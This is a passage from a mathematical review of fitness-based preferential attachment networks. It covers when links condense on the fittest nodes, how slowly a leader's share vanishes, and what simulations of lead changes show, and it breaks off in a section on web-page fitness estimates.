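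For large t, the best arrival time is about β ln t, and the leader's fitness is within about 1/t of the maximum. Dereich and colleagues proved that the leader's actual arrival time stays within a bounded random distance of a value of this order. Leaders therefore come from very early in the network's history. Doubling t roughly squares the number of nodes, for example from a million to a trillion. If β = 3, this doubling delays the leader's arrival by only about 2 units of clock time, during which the network grows about eightfold. Many fitter nodes have arrived by time t but are still too young to lead.

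Other nodes arrive at about the same time as the leader, with almost the same fitness. Dereich and colleagues showed that, in the condensing phase, the expected number of nodes bigger than a fraction z of the leader's typical size is proportional to 1/z. So if we sort the nodes into classes by size, with node sizes halving from each class to the next, each class has about twice as many nodes as the one above and about the same total number of link ends. As the network grows, more classes contribute, and the leader's share of the whole shrinks.

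### How slowly the share vanishes

*Preferential attachment with fitness* (Dereich, 2016) gives a more detailed picture for a variant of the model in which a fixed sequence of numbers replaces the random sum of fitness times degree, so nodes grow independently without any change of clock. Dereich proved that the condensate in this variant is a travelling wave. The links gather on nodes that arrived at around time β ln t or a multiple of it, with fitness within about 1/t of the maximum, and fitter nodes keep replacing less fit ones. At each moment, the links are distributed over fitness according to a gamma distribution, which is a smooth single-peaked curve when β is above 1. The number of nodes in the wave tends to infinity, "though very slowly". Dereich expected the same in the standard tree.

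Dereich pointed out that simulations of moderate size cannot show the wave. When β = 3, a quarter of the condensate should belong to nodes that arrived after time 2β ln t. In a network of a million nodes, t is about 14 and 2β ln t is about 16, so those nodes haven't arrived yet.

The scaling in Dereich's theorem also implies that a leading node's share of the condensate shrinks only about as fast as 1/ln(ln n), where n is the number of nodes. If this formula holds even at modest sizes, the share falls by about half when the network grows from a million nodes to 10^100. Someone who measured the largest node in a real network of this kind could easily conclude that its share was constant. The theorem refutes the claim about the limit, but it doesn't imply that links in an actual network are evenly divided among many nodes.

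Convergence in probability also allows rare exceptions. Dereich used the name "early birds" for nodes that are far fitter than is usual for the time they arrive, and showed that, although they are very rare, infinitely many arrive if the network grows for ever. Dereich also announced that some of them go on to capture a significant part of the links, but left the proof to later work. Such a variant network has no dominant node at almost any late time, but one may emerge occasionally.

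### Where the theorem does not apply

Dereich and colleagues ended their paper with open problems. One was to find exactly how fast the whole network grows in clock time during condensation. Another was to prove that the standard tree also has a gamma-shaped wave, for which they conjectured a shape parameter of β + 1, compared with β in Dereich's theorem for the variant. They also asked what happens when nearly maximal fitness is even rarer than a power law allows, and whether any bounded distribution lets a single node hold a lasting share.

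Mailler, Mörters and Senkevich studied the largest node for such thinner tails in *Competing growth processes with random growth rates and random birth times* (2019). Suppose the proportion of nodes fitter than η is exp(1 − (1 − η)^(−ρ)), where a larger ρ makes very fit nodes scarcer. For ρ = 1/2, the largest node arrives at a clock time of order t^(1/3), much later than the ln t of the earlier theorem, because extremely fit nodes take longer to appear.

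But this result for the standard tree requires the average of 1/(1 − η) to exceed 2, which is the same as a capacity above 1. In this family that is true only when ρ is below 1, whereas links condense only when ρ is above 1. Mailler and colleagues therefore described the leader only in cases without a condensate. In 2020 Freeman and Jordan wrote that the behaviour of the standard tree without a regularly varying tail was still unknown.

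### Linking to the fittest of a sample

When fitness is used differently, single nodes do take turns holding a share of the links that does not vanish as the network grows. In Freeman and Jordan's model, each newcomer samples R existing nodes, each with probability proportional to its degree, and links to the fittest of them. R can be fixed or vary at random between newcomers. If R² has a finite average, links condense if and only if the average of R is greater than 2.

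The threshold comes from tracing fitness back through time. For each link, the newcomer samples R existing link ends and connects to the fittest of the nodes that hold them. Half of all link ends in the network were brought by newcomers, and the trail stops at those. Existing nodes received the other half in the same way, so each of those leads back to R more. Each sampled end therefore leads back to R/2 earlier ones on average. If R/2 is 1 or less, the trail dies out, and the link goes to the best of a limited number of nodes. If R/2 is above 1, the trail may go back indefinitely and take in more and more nodes, the best of which will have nearly the maximum fitness.

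We can find the size of the condensate by counting link ends. Suppose R is always 3, and let x be the share of link ends outside the condensate. Each step adds two ends. The newcomer's own end is outside, and the received end is outside only if all three sampled ends are. In the long run, therefore,

x = (1 + x³)/2,

which gives x = 0.618, and the condensate holds the other 38% of all link ends. If R is always 2, the same reasoning gives x = (1 + x²)/2, whose only solution is x = 1, so nothing condenses. The transition is gradual. If nine newcomers in ten sample two nodes and the tenth samples three, the average is 2.1 and the condensate holds about 8%.

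Freeman and Jordan proved that this condensation is extensive whenever it occurs. Suppose we trace one new link end back from a network of n nodes to the time when it had k. For R = 3, if the trail survives, the number of link ends on it grows roughly as √(n/k). When k has fallen to about n^(1/3), this number is as large as k, so the trail includes a sizeable part of the network at that time. The trails of many link ends then lead back to largely the same pool of nodes, and the fittest node in the pool gets a sizeable share of the links. For R = 3 and a network of a million nodes, that node therefore probably arrived at around the hundredth step. For larger R it arrives later, at about step n^(1 − 2/R).

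No node stays the largest forever, because fitter nodes keep joining as the network grows and one of them eventually overtakes it. Freeman and Jordan proved that every node's degree grows without limit while its share of the links tends to zero. Several older, less fit nodes may each become the largest before a very fit newcomer does. A similar pattern occurs in population genetics, where one advantageous mutation after another sweeps through a population.

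The two models differ in how they treat nodes of nearly equal fitness. When fitness multiplies degree, two nodes close to the maximum grow at almost the same rate, so many such nodes share the condensate. When newcomers choose the fittest of a sample, the slightly fitter node beats the other whenever both are sampled. Only the ranking matters, so Freeman and Jordan could replace the fitness distribution with any other continuous one without changing how the network grows. A node that is 1% fitter than another gains as much from a comparison as one that is ten times fitter, as long as newcomers can tell which is fitter.

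## How large an advantage is needed, and of what kind

The size of the advantage matters when fitness multiplies degree instead of deciding a comparison. In the standard model, links condense only if the fittest possible node is more than twice as fit as the average newcomer, so a 5% advantage is far too small. This threshold depends on how much of the network's growth goes to newcomers, and if that share is small enough, a 5% advantage is sufficient.

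### The factor of two

Links condense in the standard model when the capacity, the average of η/(h − η), is below 1. To check this, we need the whole fitness distribution, but a simpler requirement follows from it. The curve η/(h − η) bends upwards, so spreading fitness values out around a given mean can only raise the average. If M is the mean fitness of newcomers, the capacity is therefore at least M/(h − M). This must also be below 1 for links to condense, which means that

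h > 2M.

Cipriani and Fontanari (2022) give the same dividing line in *Dynamical fitness models*. If the maximum fitness is scaled to 1, nothing condenses when the mean fitness is 1/2 or more.

For links to condense, the maximum fitness must be more than twice the mean, but that is not always enough. In Bianconi and Barabási's family of distributions, (λ + 1)(1 − η)^λ, the mean is 1/(λ + 2) and links condense only when λ is above 1, so the maximum must be more than three times the mean. For beta distributions, β must be greater than α + 1, so the maximum must be more than (2 + 1/α) times the mean. When α is large, most nodes have nearly average fitness, and a maximum just over twice the mean is enough.

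Adding up independent random draws also brings the requirement close to two. Cipriani and Fontanari proved that if a distribution has a finite capacity and a mean below half its maximum, links condense when each node's fitness is the sum of enough draws from it. At λ = 0.5, for example, the mean is 0.4, the capacity is 2 and nothing condenses. With two draws per node, the capacity drops to 0.93 and the condensate receives about 7% of new links. As the number of draws grows, the capacity approaches 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and the condensate's share approaches a third. But the fittest nodes also become much rarer. With ten draws, only about one node in 76 billion has a fitness within 10% of the maximum, so few real networks would contain even one of the nodes on which links should condense.

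If all fitness values lie within 5% of the maximum h, then η/(h − η) is at least 0.95/0.05 = 19 for every node. If C were as low as h, the nodes could absorb at least 19 times as many links as new nodes bring, so no condensation occurs. C must lie between 1.9h and 2h, and even the fittest node's degree grows no faster than t^0.526. Such a network is hard to tell apart from a Barabási–Albert network, in which every node's degree grows as t^0.5.

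### One favoured node among equals

Dorogovtsev and Mendes (2001), in *Scaling properties of scale-free evolving networks*, used a mean-field approximation to solve the case in which one node has relative advantage a and every other node, including those added later, has fitness 1.

While the favoured node is small, the sum of fitness times degree in the tree is about 2t, so the node's degree grows as t^(a/2). If a is below 2, the node grows more slowly than the network, and its share of the links shrinks towards zero. If a is above 2, the node cannot keep growing at this rate, because it would end up with more links than the network has. Its own links make up more of the sum as it grows, which slows its growth until it keeps pace with the network.

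To find where it settles, let s be the fraction of new links that it receives in the long run. Its degree is then about st, and the sum of fitness times degree is 2t + (a − 1)st. Its chance of receiving the next link must equal s, so

s = ast / (2t + (a − 1)st), which gives s = (a − 2)/(a − 1).

A node three times as fit as the others receives half of all new links. A node 2.2 times as fit receives 17%, and one ten times as fit receives 89%. Dorogovtsev and Mendes stressed that the result does not depend on the starting conditions. If the fitter node arrives late with one link, it ends up with the same share as if it had been there from the beginning.

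The favoured node intercepts new links but takes no existing links from other nodes. This makes the other nodes more equal, as Dorogovtsev and Mendes noted. Above the threshold, ordinary nodes grow as t^(1/a) instead of t^(1/2), so the old ones have less of a lead over the young ones.

The threshold of two is exact, even though the calculation uses averages. The network corresponds to an urn with two colours, one for the favoured node and one for all the others. Drawing a favoured ball adds one ball of each colour, and drawing an ordinary ball adds two ordinary balls. The urn is called triangular because ordinary draws never add favoured balls. Janson (2024) proved in *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* that the number of balls of each colour in such urns grows as a fixed power of the number of draws, sometimes with a logarithmic factor, multiplied by a positive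 constant that may be random. For the favoured node, the power is a/2 when a is below 2, and 1 when a is above 2. At a = 2, its share falls in proportion to 1/ln t.

Below the threshold, early luck therefore fixes a random factor that permanently multiplies the node's degree, but above it the share settles at the same value in every run, regardless of early luck.

A node with a 5% advantage is far below the threshold. Its degree grows only as t^0.525, so the network would have to grow 10^40-fold before the node had, on average, ten times as many links as an ordinary node of the same age.

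### Entry and reinforcement

In the standard tree, newcomers hold one end of every new link and thus take half of all growth, which is why the threshold is so high. Dereich and colleagues treated a more general model that separates the two kinds of growth. Each node has a number of units, which in the tree are link ends. Growth events occur at each node at a rate equal to its fitness times its units, and each event can have two effects:

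- With probability b, it founds a new node, which has one unit and a random fitness.
- With probability g, it adds a unit to the node that caused it.

Each event produces one or both effects. In the standard tree, both probabilities are 1. If exactly one effect occurs each time, so that g = 1 − b, the model describes a population in which a fraction b of offspring are mutants with a new fitness and the rest inherit their parent's fitness.

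Dereich and colleagues proved that units condense when

(b/g) × (average of η/(h − η)) < 1.

The convexity argument now requires the maximum fitness to exceed 1 + b/g times the mean. The balance for a lone favoured node also gives a threshold of 1 + b/g, and the node's long-run share of all units is

(ga/(b + g) − 1)/(a − 1).

Dorogovtsev and Mendes had already published an equivalent formula for a directed network. In their version, each new node starts with n incoming links, and m other links go to nodes in proportion to their fitness times their number of incoming links. The threshold is then 1 + n/m.

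With a 5% advantage, the outcome depends strongly on the rate of entry. The table assumes that g = 1 − b.

| Entry, b | Threshold for a | Long-run share at a = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.000 | none |
| 5% | 1.053 | none |
| 4% | 1.042 | 16% |
| 2% | 1.020 | 58% |
| 1% | 1.010 | 79% |
| 0.1% | 1.001 | 98% |

Each additional percentage point of entry lowers the favoured node's long-run share by 21 percentage points, until the share reaches zero at b = 4.8%.

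Entry can be low in this sense even if new nodes arrive constantly, as long as each one brings little weight of its own. In Dereich and Ortgiese's version of the model, a newcomer starts with weight 1 no matter how many links it adds. If each newcomer adds m links, the threshold is 1 + 1/m, which is about 1.33 for three links and 1.05 for twenty.

Dorogovtsev and Mendes roughly estimated the corresponding numbers for the web. Someone who puts up a new page usually arranges for one link to it, while around ten other links appear elsewhere. This would put the threshold at about 1.1. In their model the threshold is also one less than the exponent of the distribution of incoming links, so the measured exponent of 2.1 gives the same figure. The estimate leaves out the removal of pages and the loss of interest in old ones, and they warned that it gives only the scale of the quantities involved.

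### How long a small advantage takes

The shares in the table are limits, and a network may have to become unrealistically large to approach them. According to *Evolution of networks*, the gap between the favoured node's share and its final value shrinks as a power of time, with an exponent that approaches zero near the threshold. At a = 1.05 and b = 1%, the exponent is 0.038, so the network has to grow about 80-million-fold to halve the gap.

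The earlier stages are slow too. If the favoured node starts with 1% of all units, the mean-field equation implies that the network has to grow by a factor of about 10^48 before the node reaches half of its final 79%. If the node were twice as fit as the others, growth by a factor of 210 would take it halfway to a final share of 98%. An advantage that lets a node win in the limit may therefore have no visible effect on which nodes hold the links in any network that could exist.

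In a closed population, where b is zero, the threshold is 1, so with any advantage the fittest node's share eventually approaches 1. This case is an urn in which each draw adds only balls of the colour drawn, and Janson's theorem also covers it. If one node has fitness 1.05 and the others have fitness 1, the others together grow as n^0.952, where n is the total number of units. Their share falls to zero, although all of them keep growing.

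The takeover is slow here too. Suppose two nodes start with the same large number of units and one is 5% fitter. By the time the fitter node holds 90% of the total, the less fit one will have grown, on average, by a factor of 9^20, or about 10^19. If they start with only a few units each, early luck can easily outweigh the difference in fitness for most of that time.

### Why a lone node can remain the hub

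A lone node above the threshold is a persistent hub in the strict sense because, by assumption, it is fitter than every future newcomer. Nodes that draw their fitness from a continuous distribution are never persistent hubs in this sense, even when links condense, because fitter competitors keep arriving.

When fitness is drawn at random, strengthening its effect does not help an early leader stay ahead. In Godrèche and Luck's zero-temperature limit, every new link goes to the fittest node so far. All nodes are equally likely to be the fittest, so the fittest of the first n nodes is still the fittest among N nodes with probability n/N. For example, the fittest of the first thousand nodes has a one in a thousand chance of still being the fittest when the network has a million.

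Equally fit newcomers also end a lone node's permanent share, but this can take a very long time. Dorogovtsev and Mendes studied a mixture in which a fixed fraction of newcomers has the same advantage. If one newcomer in 100 is three times as fit as the rest, their equations give the favoured nodes together 26% of all link ends, close to the 25% that a lone node would hold. Each one's number of links grows as t^0.981, so its share eventually vanishes, but the network must grow about 10^16-fold for that share to halve. In practice, the first favoured node could look like a persistent hub.

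If the network has a fixed number of equally favoured nodes and no more arrive, together they hold as many links as a single favoured node would. They divide these links as in a classical Pólya urn, so each node keeps a random but lasting share. If one node is even slightly fitter than the others, it eventually takes all the group's links. Dorogovtsev and Mendes noted that this may take very long when the difference is small.

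### Advantages that add to degree or decide comparisons

An advantage can also be a fixed bonus rather than a multiplier of a node's links. For example, advertising can bring a website a steady stream of visitors however many links it has. Lodewijks and Ortgiese (2020), in *A phase transition for preferential attachment models with additive fitness*, studied networks in which a node's chance of gaining a new link is proportional to the number of links it has received plus its fitness.

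In this model, a node with 5% more fitness than another of the same age also has 5% more received links on average, however large the network gets. This is because the sum of a node's received links and its fitness grows by the same factor, on average, for all nodes of the same age. With multiplicative fitness, the corresponding lead is 41% after the network grows a millionfold, and it keeps increasing.

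Lodewijks and Ortgiese proved that condensation does not occur if additive fitness has a finite mean. In that case, nodes of each fitness receive links in proportion to that fitness. *Evolution of networks* treats random additive fitness as if every node had the average value. Lodewijks and Ortgiese showed that this works for the largest degrees only if very large fitness values are rare enough. Otherwise, the largest degree can grow as fast as the largest fitness value in the network, even when the mean is finite.

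When the mean bonus is infinite, the largest node can hold a share of links that does not vanish. This happens, for example, if the proportion of nodes with a bonus above x falls as x^(−1/2). But each node eventually stops gaining links, because newcomers with ever larger bonuses attract them instead. Hubs are therefore temporary, and a typical node receives no links. Additive fitness can thus concentrate links only if the bonuses differ enormously between nodes.

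In Freeman and Jordan's model, by contrast, each newcomer links to the fittest node in a sample, so a node that is fitter than all others by any margin gets the link whenever it is sampled. If each newcomer samples three link ends, this node eventually holds 38% of all link ends, the same share that the whole condensate holds when fitness varies. Its share also grows quickly, rising from 1% to half of its final value while the network grows about 1,700-fold. If newcomers sample only two ends, however, its share tends to zero no matter how fit it is.

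### Advantages that change over time

Cipriani and Fontanari let fitness vary over time. In one version, a node's fitness at any step is the sum of its most recent random draws, so old draws drop out. They proved that condensation does not occur in this version, because each node's good and bad spells average out in the long run.

The theorem assumes that all nodes draw from the same distribution. Because only the lasting part of an advantage matters, mean-field reasoning suggests that a node whose draws were 5% higher on average would behave roughly like one with a constant fitness of 1.05, and that the usual thresholds would apply.

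For two other versions, Cipriani and Fontanari have simulations and conjectures but no proof:

- If a node adds up draws for a fixed number of steps after it arrives and then keeps the total, links seem to condense whenever they would with the same total fixed from the start.
- If the number of draws that a node adds up grows in proportion to the size of the network, a condensate also seems to appear.

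The second conjecture is hard to reconcile with an older approximation. A node that keeps adding draws has a fitness roughly proportional to its age. Dorogovtsev and Mendes derived an equation for networks in which attractiveness depends on age in this way. In its solution, every node grows as about t^0.70, so no node would keep a lasting share.

Dorogovtsev and Mendes also considered nodes that lose their appeal with age, as scientific papers do, by multiplying a node's chance of a new link by its age to the power −Δ. For small Δ, the degrees of ordinary nodes grow with an exponent of about 0.5 − 0.31Δ. To keep a lasting share of the links, a lone favoured node needs an advantage equal to the reciprocal of this exponent, so at Δ = 0.1 the threshold rises from 2 to 2.13. When Δ is above 1, the network becomes more like a chain, and no fixed advantage is enough. These are also mean-field results.

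### Attachment that is weaker or stronger than proportional

So far, a node's chance of gaining a new link has been proportional to its fitness times its number of links, k. Suppose instead that the chance is proportional to fitness times k^p, where p can differ from 1.

If p is below 1, a small advantage stops compounding. In the mean-field approximation, k^(1−p) increases at a rate proportional to fitness, so the ratio between the degrees of two old nodes approaches a^(1/(1−p)), where a is the ratio of their fitnesses. A 5% advantage leads to 10% more links at p = 0.5 and 63% more at p = 0.9. The ratio levels off even in a closed population, so a slightly fitter node never takes over. With random fitness values up to some maximum, the equation for the normaliser always has a solution, so condensation does not occur.

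If p is above 1, links concentrate even when all nodes are equally fit, because a node that pulls ahead early then gains links even faster. Fitness matters less than a head start. At p = 2, a node with a 5% fitness advantage beats a large rival only if it starts with at least 95% as many links. At p = 1.1, it needs at least 61% as many. Exact proportionality (p = 1) is a special case in which a slight advantage can make up for any head start, given enough time.

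In *Condensation phase transition in nonlinear fitness networks*, Su, Zhang and Zhang (2011) simulated the combined rule with two links per newcomer. They varied p and the temperature, which controls how unequal the nodes' fitnesses are. They found a condensate at every temperature at p = 2 and none at p = 0.3. But they reported a transition at p = 0.7, where the mean-field argument rules one out.

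Su and colleagues' evidence for that transition is weak. They ran each network for only 1,000 steps and located transitions by checking when the normaliser crossed the maximum fitness. This test makes sense at p = 1, where the normaliser sets the growth exponent, but it lacks that basis at other values of p. They cautioned that the test doesn't always identify a condensate.

A node can also have the most links permanently without keeping a lasting share of them. Iyer (2024), in *Persistent hubs in CMJ branching processes with independent increments and preferential attachment trees*, discusses trees in which all nodes have the same fitness and a node of degree k gains a new link with probability proportional to f(k). The conjecture is that one node eventually takes a permanent lead if and only if the sum of 1/f(k)² over all k is finite. For f(k) = k^p, the sum is finite when p is above 1/2.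 Several mathematicians have proved the conjecture for broad classes of functions, and Iyer extended their results. The proofs do not cover nodes with individual fitness values, because they assume that the waiting times between a node's successive links are independent.

### Links that decay

In most real networks, links also disappear. If every link is equally likely to disappear, the favoured node and the ordinary ones lose the same fraction of their links, and in a mean-field calculation the losses cancel out of the threshold. The threshold remains the number of link ends that newcomers bring for themselves divided by the number that attach preferentially to existing nodes.

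Replacing lost links can lower the threshold, because each replacement gives the favoured node another chance to gain a link. *Condensation and topological phase transitions in a dynamical network model with rewiring* (2013) describes a growing network in which r old links move to a new end for every link that a newcomer brings. If the links to be moved are chosen at random and reattach with probability proportional to fitness times degree, the threshold is 1 + 1/(1 + r), or 1.05 when r = 19.

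In the model, nodes also differ in how easily they lose links, which acts as another form of fitness. If links reattach in proportion to degree alone, a node that loses links at a rate 5% lower than all other nodes has a growth exponent of 0.5 + 0.025r, which reaches 1 at r = 20. When far more links move than arrive, a slight advantage in keeping links can therefore lead to a lasting share, as can a slight advantage in gaining them.

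Decay has the opposite effect if newcomers have some attractiveness that does not decay. *Evolution of networks* covers a case where nodes have a permanent bonus on top of their links, while the links disappear at random. If the network otherwise follows the Barabási–Albert model and one link disappears for every five added, the balance for a lone node gives a threshold of 2.25 instead of 2. The threshold is higher because decay removes links the favoured node has accumulated but leaves the newcomers' bonus intact.

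Recent simulations of decaying links do not test for condensation. In *Evolving Networks Created by Preferential Attachment and Decay*, Downes (2026) grew networks of 10,000 nodes and then, without adding more nodes, added and deleted about 1,000 links at each of 300 steps. When the links to delete were chosen by ordinary preferential attachment, the degree distribution drifted towards a bell curve. The distribution stayed closer to a power law when links to low-degree nodes were more likely to be deleted.

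The drift occurs because Downes picked nodes at random to start the new links, so every node kept gaining link ends whatever its degree. This has the same levelling effect as the entry of new nodes. In a mean-field version with random deletion, a lone favoured node again needs an advantage of more than two, even though the population is closed. The absence of new nodes therefore helps a slightly fitter node only if nodes also gain links in proportion to their degree.

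## Simulations of who leads and for how long

In a simulated network of 100,000 nodes, one node often takes the lead early and keeps it until the run ends. Bianconi and Barabási concluded in 2001 that such a winner keeps its share of the links forever. Later simulations showed that the leader changes, but so rarely that a run of any practical length has only a few leaders.

### Leaders among equally fit nodes

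A node can lead for a long time without being fitter than its rivals. Godrèche, Grandclaude and Luck (2009), in *Statistics of leaders and lead changes in growing networks*, grew a million Barabási–Albert trees of 100,000 nodes from each of two starting positions that give the first node different head starts. Extrapolating to infinite size gives an average of only 2.2 different leaders from one starting position and 1.9 from the other. The first node keeps the lead forever in 28% and 39% of runs respectively.

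Lead changes eventually stop in every run, but their average number keeps growing, roughly as 0.4 ln n in a network of n nodes. In a few runs, two nodes stay almost level and swap the lead many times, which raises the average.

Preferential attachment protects the early leader. When Godrèche and colleagues instead let newcomers link to any node with equal probability, about two new leaders appeared each time the network grew a thousandfold.

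### The winner of 2001

Bianconi and Barabási simulated networks of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 nodes in which fitness varies and each new node brings two links. They drew energies between 0 and 1 with density 2ε and plotted the most connected node's share of the links against temperature. At low temperatures the share was the same at all three sizes, but at high temperatures it was smaller in larger networks. They took the constant share as evidence that the fittest node holds a fixed fraction of the links.

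The plot could not show this, because it gave the share of whichever node had the most links at each network size. That node was not necessarily the fittest, or the same one throughout.

The network sizes were also too close together to reveal a slow decline. A share that falls as 1/ln(ln n), the rate suggested by the later theorems, drops by only 21% between 1,000 and 100,000 nodes. Bianconi and Barabási averaged the normaliser over 30 runs at the largest size. If they did the same for the leader's share, chance variation between runs would give that average an error of about 8%, judging by the spread Godrèche and Luck later measured at a low temperature.

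### A leader against a newcomer

In *Dynamics of condensation in growing complex networks*, Ferretti and Bianconi (2008) asked whether a fitter node that arrives later can displace an established leader.

The simplified model contains only two nodes, a leader with k links and a newcomer with one. The newcomer is a record, meaning that it is fitter than every node before it. At each step, one of the two nodes gains a link, with probability proportional to its fitness times its degree.

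Let a be the newcomer's fitness divided by the leader's. By the time the leader's degree has grown by a factor x, the newcomer's has grown by about x^a. The newcomer draws level when x^a = kx, which gives

x = k^(1/(a−1)).

If the leader starts with 100 links and the newcomer is twice as fit, the newcomer catches up when each has about 10,000 links. If the newcomer is 5% fitter, it catches up when each has about 10^42 links.

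Meanwhile, even fitter nodes may arrive. A fitness record set at step s remains unbroken at step t with probability s/t, so it has a 50% chance of lasting until the network doubles in size. For the triangular distribution, the lowest energy among t nodes is about t^(−1/2), or 0.1 among 100 nodes and 0.003 among 100,000. New records improve on earlier ones by less as they approach the maximum fitness.

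Ferretti and Bianconi combined these two results to estimate the chance that a record takes the lead before the next record arrives. If the leader has 100 links at step 200, a newcomer that is twice as fit needs 10,000 to 20,000 steps to catch up, so its chance is 1% to 2%. If the newcomer is 5% fitter, the chance is practically zero.

They then simulated 10,000 full networks for up to 100,000 steps each. The proportion of records that overtook the leader in time fell as k^(−α), where k is the leader's degree and α was at least 1. A leader with ten times as many links was therefore at most a tenth as likely to lose its place to a given record. The exponent α was larger at higher temperatures, where nodes differ less in fitness.

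They define the waiting time for a long-lasting leader as the time after which a new record has less than a chosen chance of overtaking the leader. With that chance set at 10% and α = 1, their formula gives about 20 steps at T = 0.4, 400 at T = 0.05 and 9,400 at T = 0.70, just below the condensation threshold. The wait is long near the threshold because the leader holds few links, and near zero temperature because fitness differences are so large that a new record can overtake almost any leader.

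Ferretti and Bianconi concluded that after this wait a single node, typically not the fittest, dominates for a very long time. In their approximation, there is even a fixed chance that no later node with record fitness ever displaces it, because each one is much less likely to do so than the one before.

But their calculation ends each contest when the next record arrives. In the network, the earlier newcomer keeps growing and may take the lead much later.

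### Old records take the lead

Godrèche and Luck found that most new leaders are such old records. They ran 100,000 networks from each of the two starting positions, again drawing energies from a triangular distribution. They put the critical temperature at 0.7117, refining the lower bound of 0.551 given by Bianconi and Barabási's formula.

If we number the nodes in order of arrival, the leader's number grows roughly as ((ln n)/T)², both above and below the critical temperature. When a network grows from 10^5 to 10^10 nodes, ln n doubles, so the leader's number only quadruples. A later theorem by Dereich and colleagues gives an arrival time of the same order.

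Godrèche and Luck found that, at the critical temperature, there was about an 87% chance that the leader had once been the fittest node. At low temperatures, this was almost certain.

New leaders therefore keep appearing, but ever more slowly. The first N nodes include about ln N records, and leaders come from roughly the first (ln n)² nodes, so the number of different leaders grows at most as about 2 ln(ln n). Growth from 10^5 to 10^10 nodes adds at most 1.4 leaders on average, and growth from there to 10^20 adds at most another 1.4. Godrèche and Luck called a quantitative check of this law practically impossible. The law also holds without condensation, so one cannot tell from the rate of lead changes whether a network has a condensate.

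The leader can be much less fit than the best node present. For triangular energies, the limit law of Dereich and colleagues implies that the leader's fitness in a network of n nodes is typically about 2/ln n below the maximum possible fitness. If this already holds at 100,000 nodes, the leader has a fitness of about 0.83. At T = 0.4, the fittest node in such a network has a fitness of about 0.99, which is about 20% higher, but it arrived too late to catch up.

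Even at zero temperature, where the fittest node receives every new link, some records never become the leader. *A record-driven growth process* (2008) calculates that 62% of records do. The rest stop receiving links when a new record appears, before they can overtake the leader.

At a low but positive temperature, the network at first behaves in the same way, but then lead changes slow down sharply and become rare. In Godrèche and Luck's runs at T = 0.2, this slowdown began when the network had only about 90 nodes.

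### Why larger simulations barely help

Godrèche and Luck also worked out how far a finite network is from its limit. Suppose that the maximum fitness is 1, and a node's fitness falls short of it by δ. At the condensation threshold, the growth law gives such nodes an average degree of 1/δ in an infinite tree. In a tree of n nodes, the average is only about

(1 − n^(−δ))/δ.

Nodes with a fitness of 0.99 should eventually average 100 links. They average 11 when the network has 10^5 nodes and 21 when it has 10^10, and they reach 50 only at about 10^30. The fittest nodes, unlike less fit ones, have had too little time to collect their links.

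This shortfall mainly affects nodes within about 1/ln n of the maximum fitness. With triangular energies, the fraction of nodes that close to the maximum is proportional to 1/(ln n)², and each lacks about ln n links. Multiplying the two gives a total shortfall proportional to 1/ln n. More generally, if the fraction of nodes with energy below x falls as x^θ, the shortfall is proportional to 1/(ln n)^(θ−1).

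A network with this shortfall looks more condensed than it will be in the limit, because links that the growth law will eventually place seem to be left over. The shortfall also raises the apparent critical temperature. In their simulations, Bianconi and Barabási looked for the temperature at which the normaliser C crosses the maximum fitness. By Godrèche and Luck's formula, this crossing is about 0.53/ln n above the true critical temperature for triangular energies.

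| Nodes | Average degree at fitness 0.99 | Missing capacity at the threshold | Apparent critical temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 7 | 0.147 | 0.789 |
| 10^5 | 11 | 0.088 | 0.758 |
| 10^10 | 21 | 0.044 | 0.735 |
| 10^20 | 37 | 0.022 | 0.723 |
| No limit | 100 | 0 | 0.712 |

At T = 0.74, a network would therefore pass this test for condensation at 10^5 nodes and fail it at 10^10. Godrèche and Luck's simulations supported the formula. Plotted against 1/ln n, the apparent critical temperature approached a straight line that extrapolated to 0.711.

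Growing the network from 10^5 to 10^10 nodes only halves the error. The same growth would reduce corrections about 300-fold in the Barabási–Albert tree, where they shrink as n^(−1/2). Simulations can therefore determine which of several equally fit nodes leads, but not the limiting behavior near a condensation threshold.

### The inferred hierarchy

Below the critical temperature, Godrèche and Luck saw several large nodes instead of one. At T = 0.2, the condensate should contain 87% of new links. They estimated that in a very large network the leader would hold 46% on average and the second-largest node 10%, with the rest of the condensate on smaller nodes. The leader's share varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points.

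From these results they inferred an endless hierarchy in which the largest node, the second largest and so on would each hold a share that fluctuates forever but does not shrink to zero. The nodes in these positions could change, while the average share of each position stayed fixed.

The theorem of Dereich and colleagues contradicts this inference, because it shows that the largest share, and therefore every node's share, tends to zero. They concluded that the phenomenon is apparently "too subtle to be reliably captured by non-rigorous techniques".

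The extrapolation can produce such an error. Godrèche and Luck plotted the average shares against 1/(ln n)² and extrapolated to 1/(ln n)² = 0, which corresponds to an infinite network. The same method gives the wrong limit for 1/ln(ln n), which tends to zero as n grows. This quantity equals 0.45 at 10^4 nodes and 0.41 at 10^5, and a straight line through these two points gives a limit of 0.34. A share that vanished this slowly would therefore appear to settle at a positive value.

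The more recent review *Complex Quantum Networks* (2023) describes the condensed phase as a succession of super-hubs. Each gains links in proportion to time, "albeit eventually with logarithmic corrections", until the next leader emerges. In a network of realistic size, this succession can look exactly like one node leading permanently.

In other models, a node that leads throughout a simulation does keep the lead permanently. *Persistent Hubs and Sharp Asymptotics in Eigenvector Preferential Attachment Trees* (2026) studies trees in which new nodes favour those with high eigenvector centrality, which depends on how central a node's neighbours are. The leader stayed the same from step 631 to step 20,000 in all 24 simulated trees, and the paper proves that the lead eventually stops changing hands. The leader's degree grows only as about t^(2/3), so its share still vanishes. In the fitness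 model with triangular energies, the doubly logarithmic law predicts fewer than one new leader between the same steps, so many runs would look just as stable even though the lead is temporary.

The leader's arrival time can be more informative than its share. In Freeman and Jordan's model with samples of three, successive leaders keep a lasting share. As that network grows from 10^5 to 10^10 nodes, the leader's typical arrival moves from about step 50 to step 2,000, a roughly fortyfold change, compared with fourfold in the fitness model.

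## Fitness measured in real networks and in a market experiment

The programmer of a simulation chooses each node's fitness, but researchers studying a real network have to infer it from how fast the node gains links. That rate also depends on the node's age, the links it already has and luck, so different methods can produce very different fitness estimates from the same data.

### Web pages

The growth law gives a direct way to estimate fitness, because a plot of the logarithm of a node's degree against the logarithm of time should be a straight line with slope η/C. Fitter nodes therefore have steeper lines. In *Experience versus Talent Shapes the Structure of the Web*, Kong, Sarshar and Roychowdhury (2009) used this method on 13 monthly crawls of about 17,500 web hosts, from June 2006 to June 2007. Each crawl contained more than 22 million pages, and about 10 million pages lasted the whole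 year.

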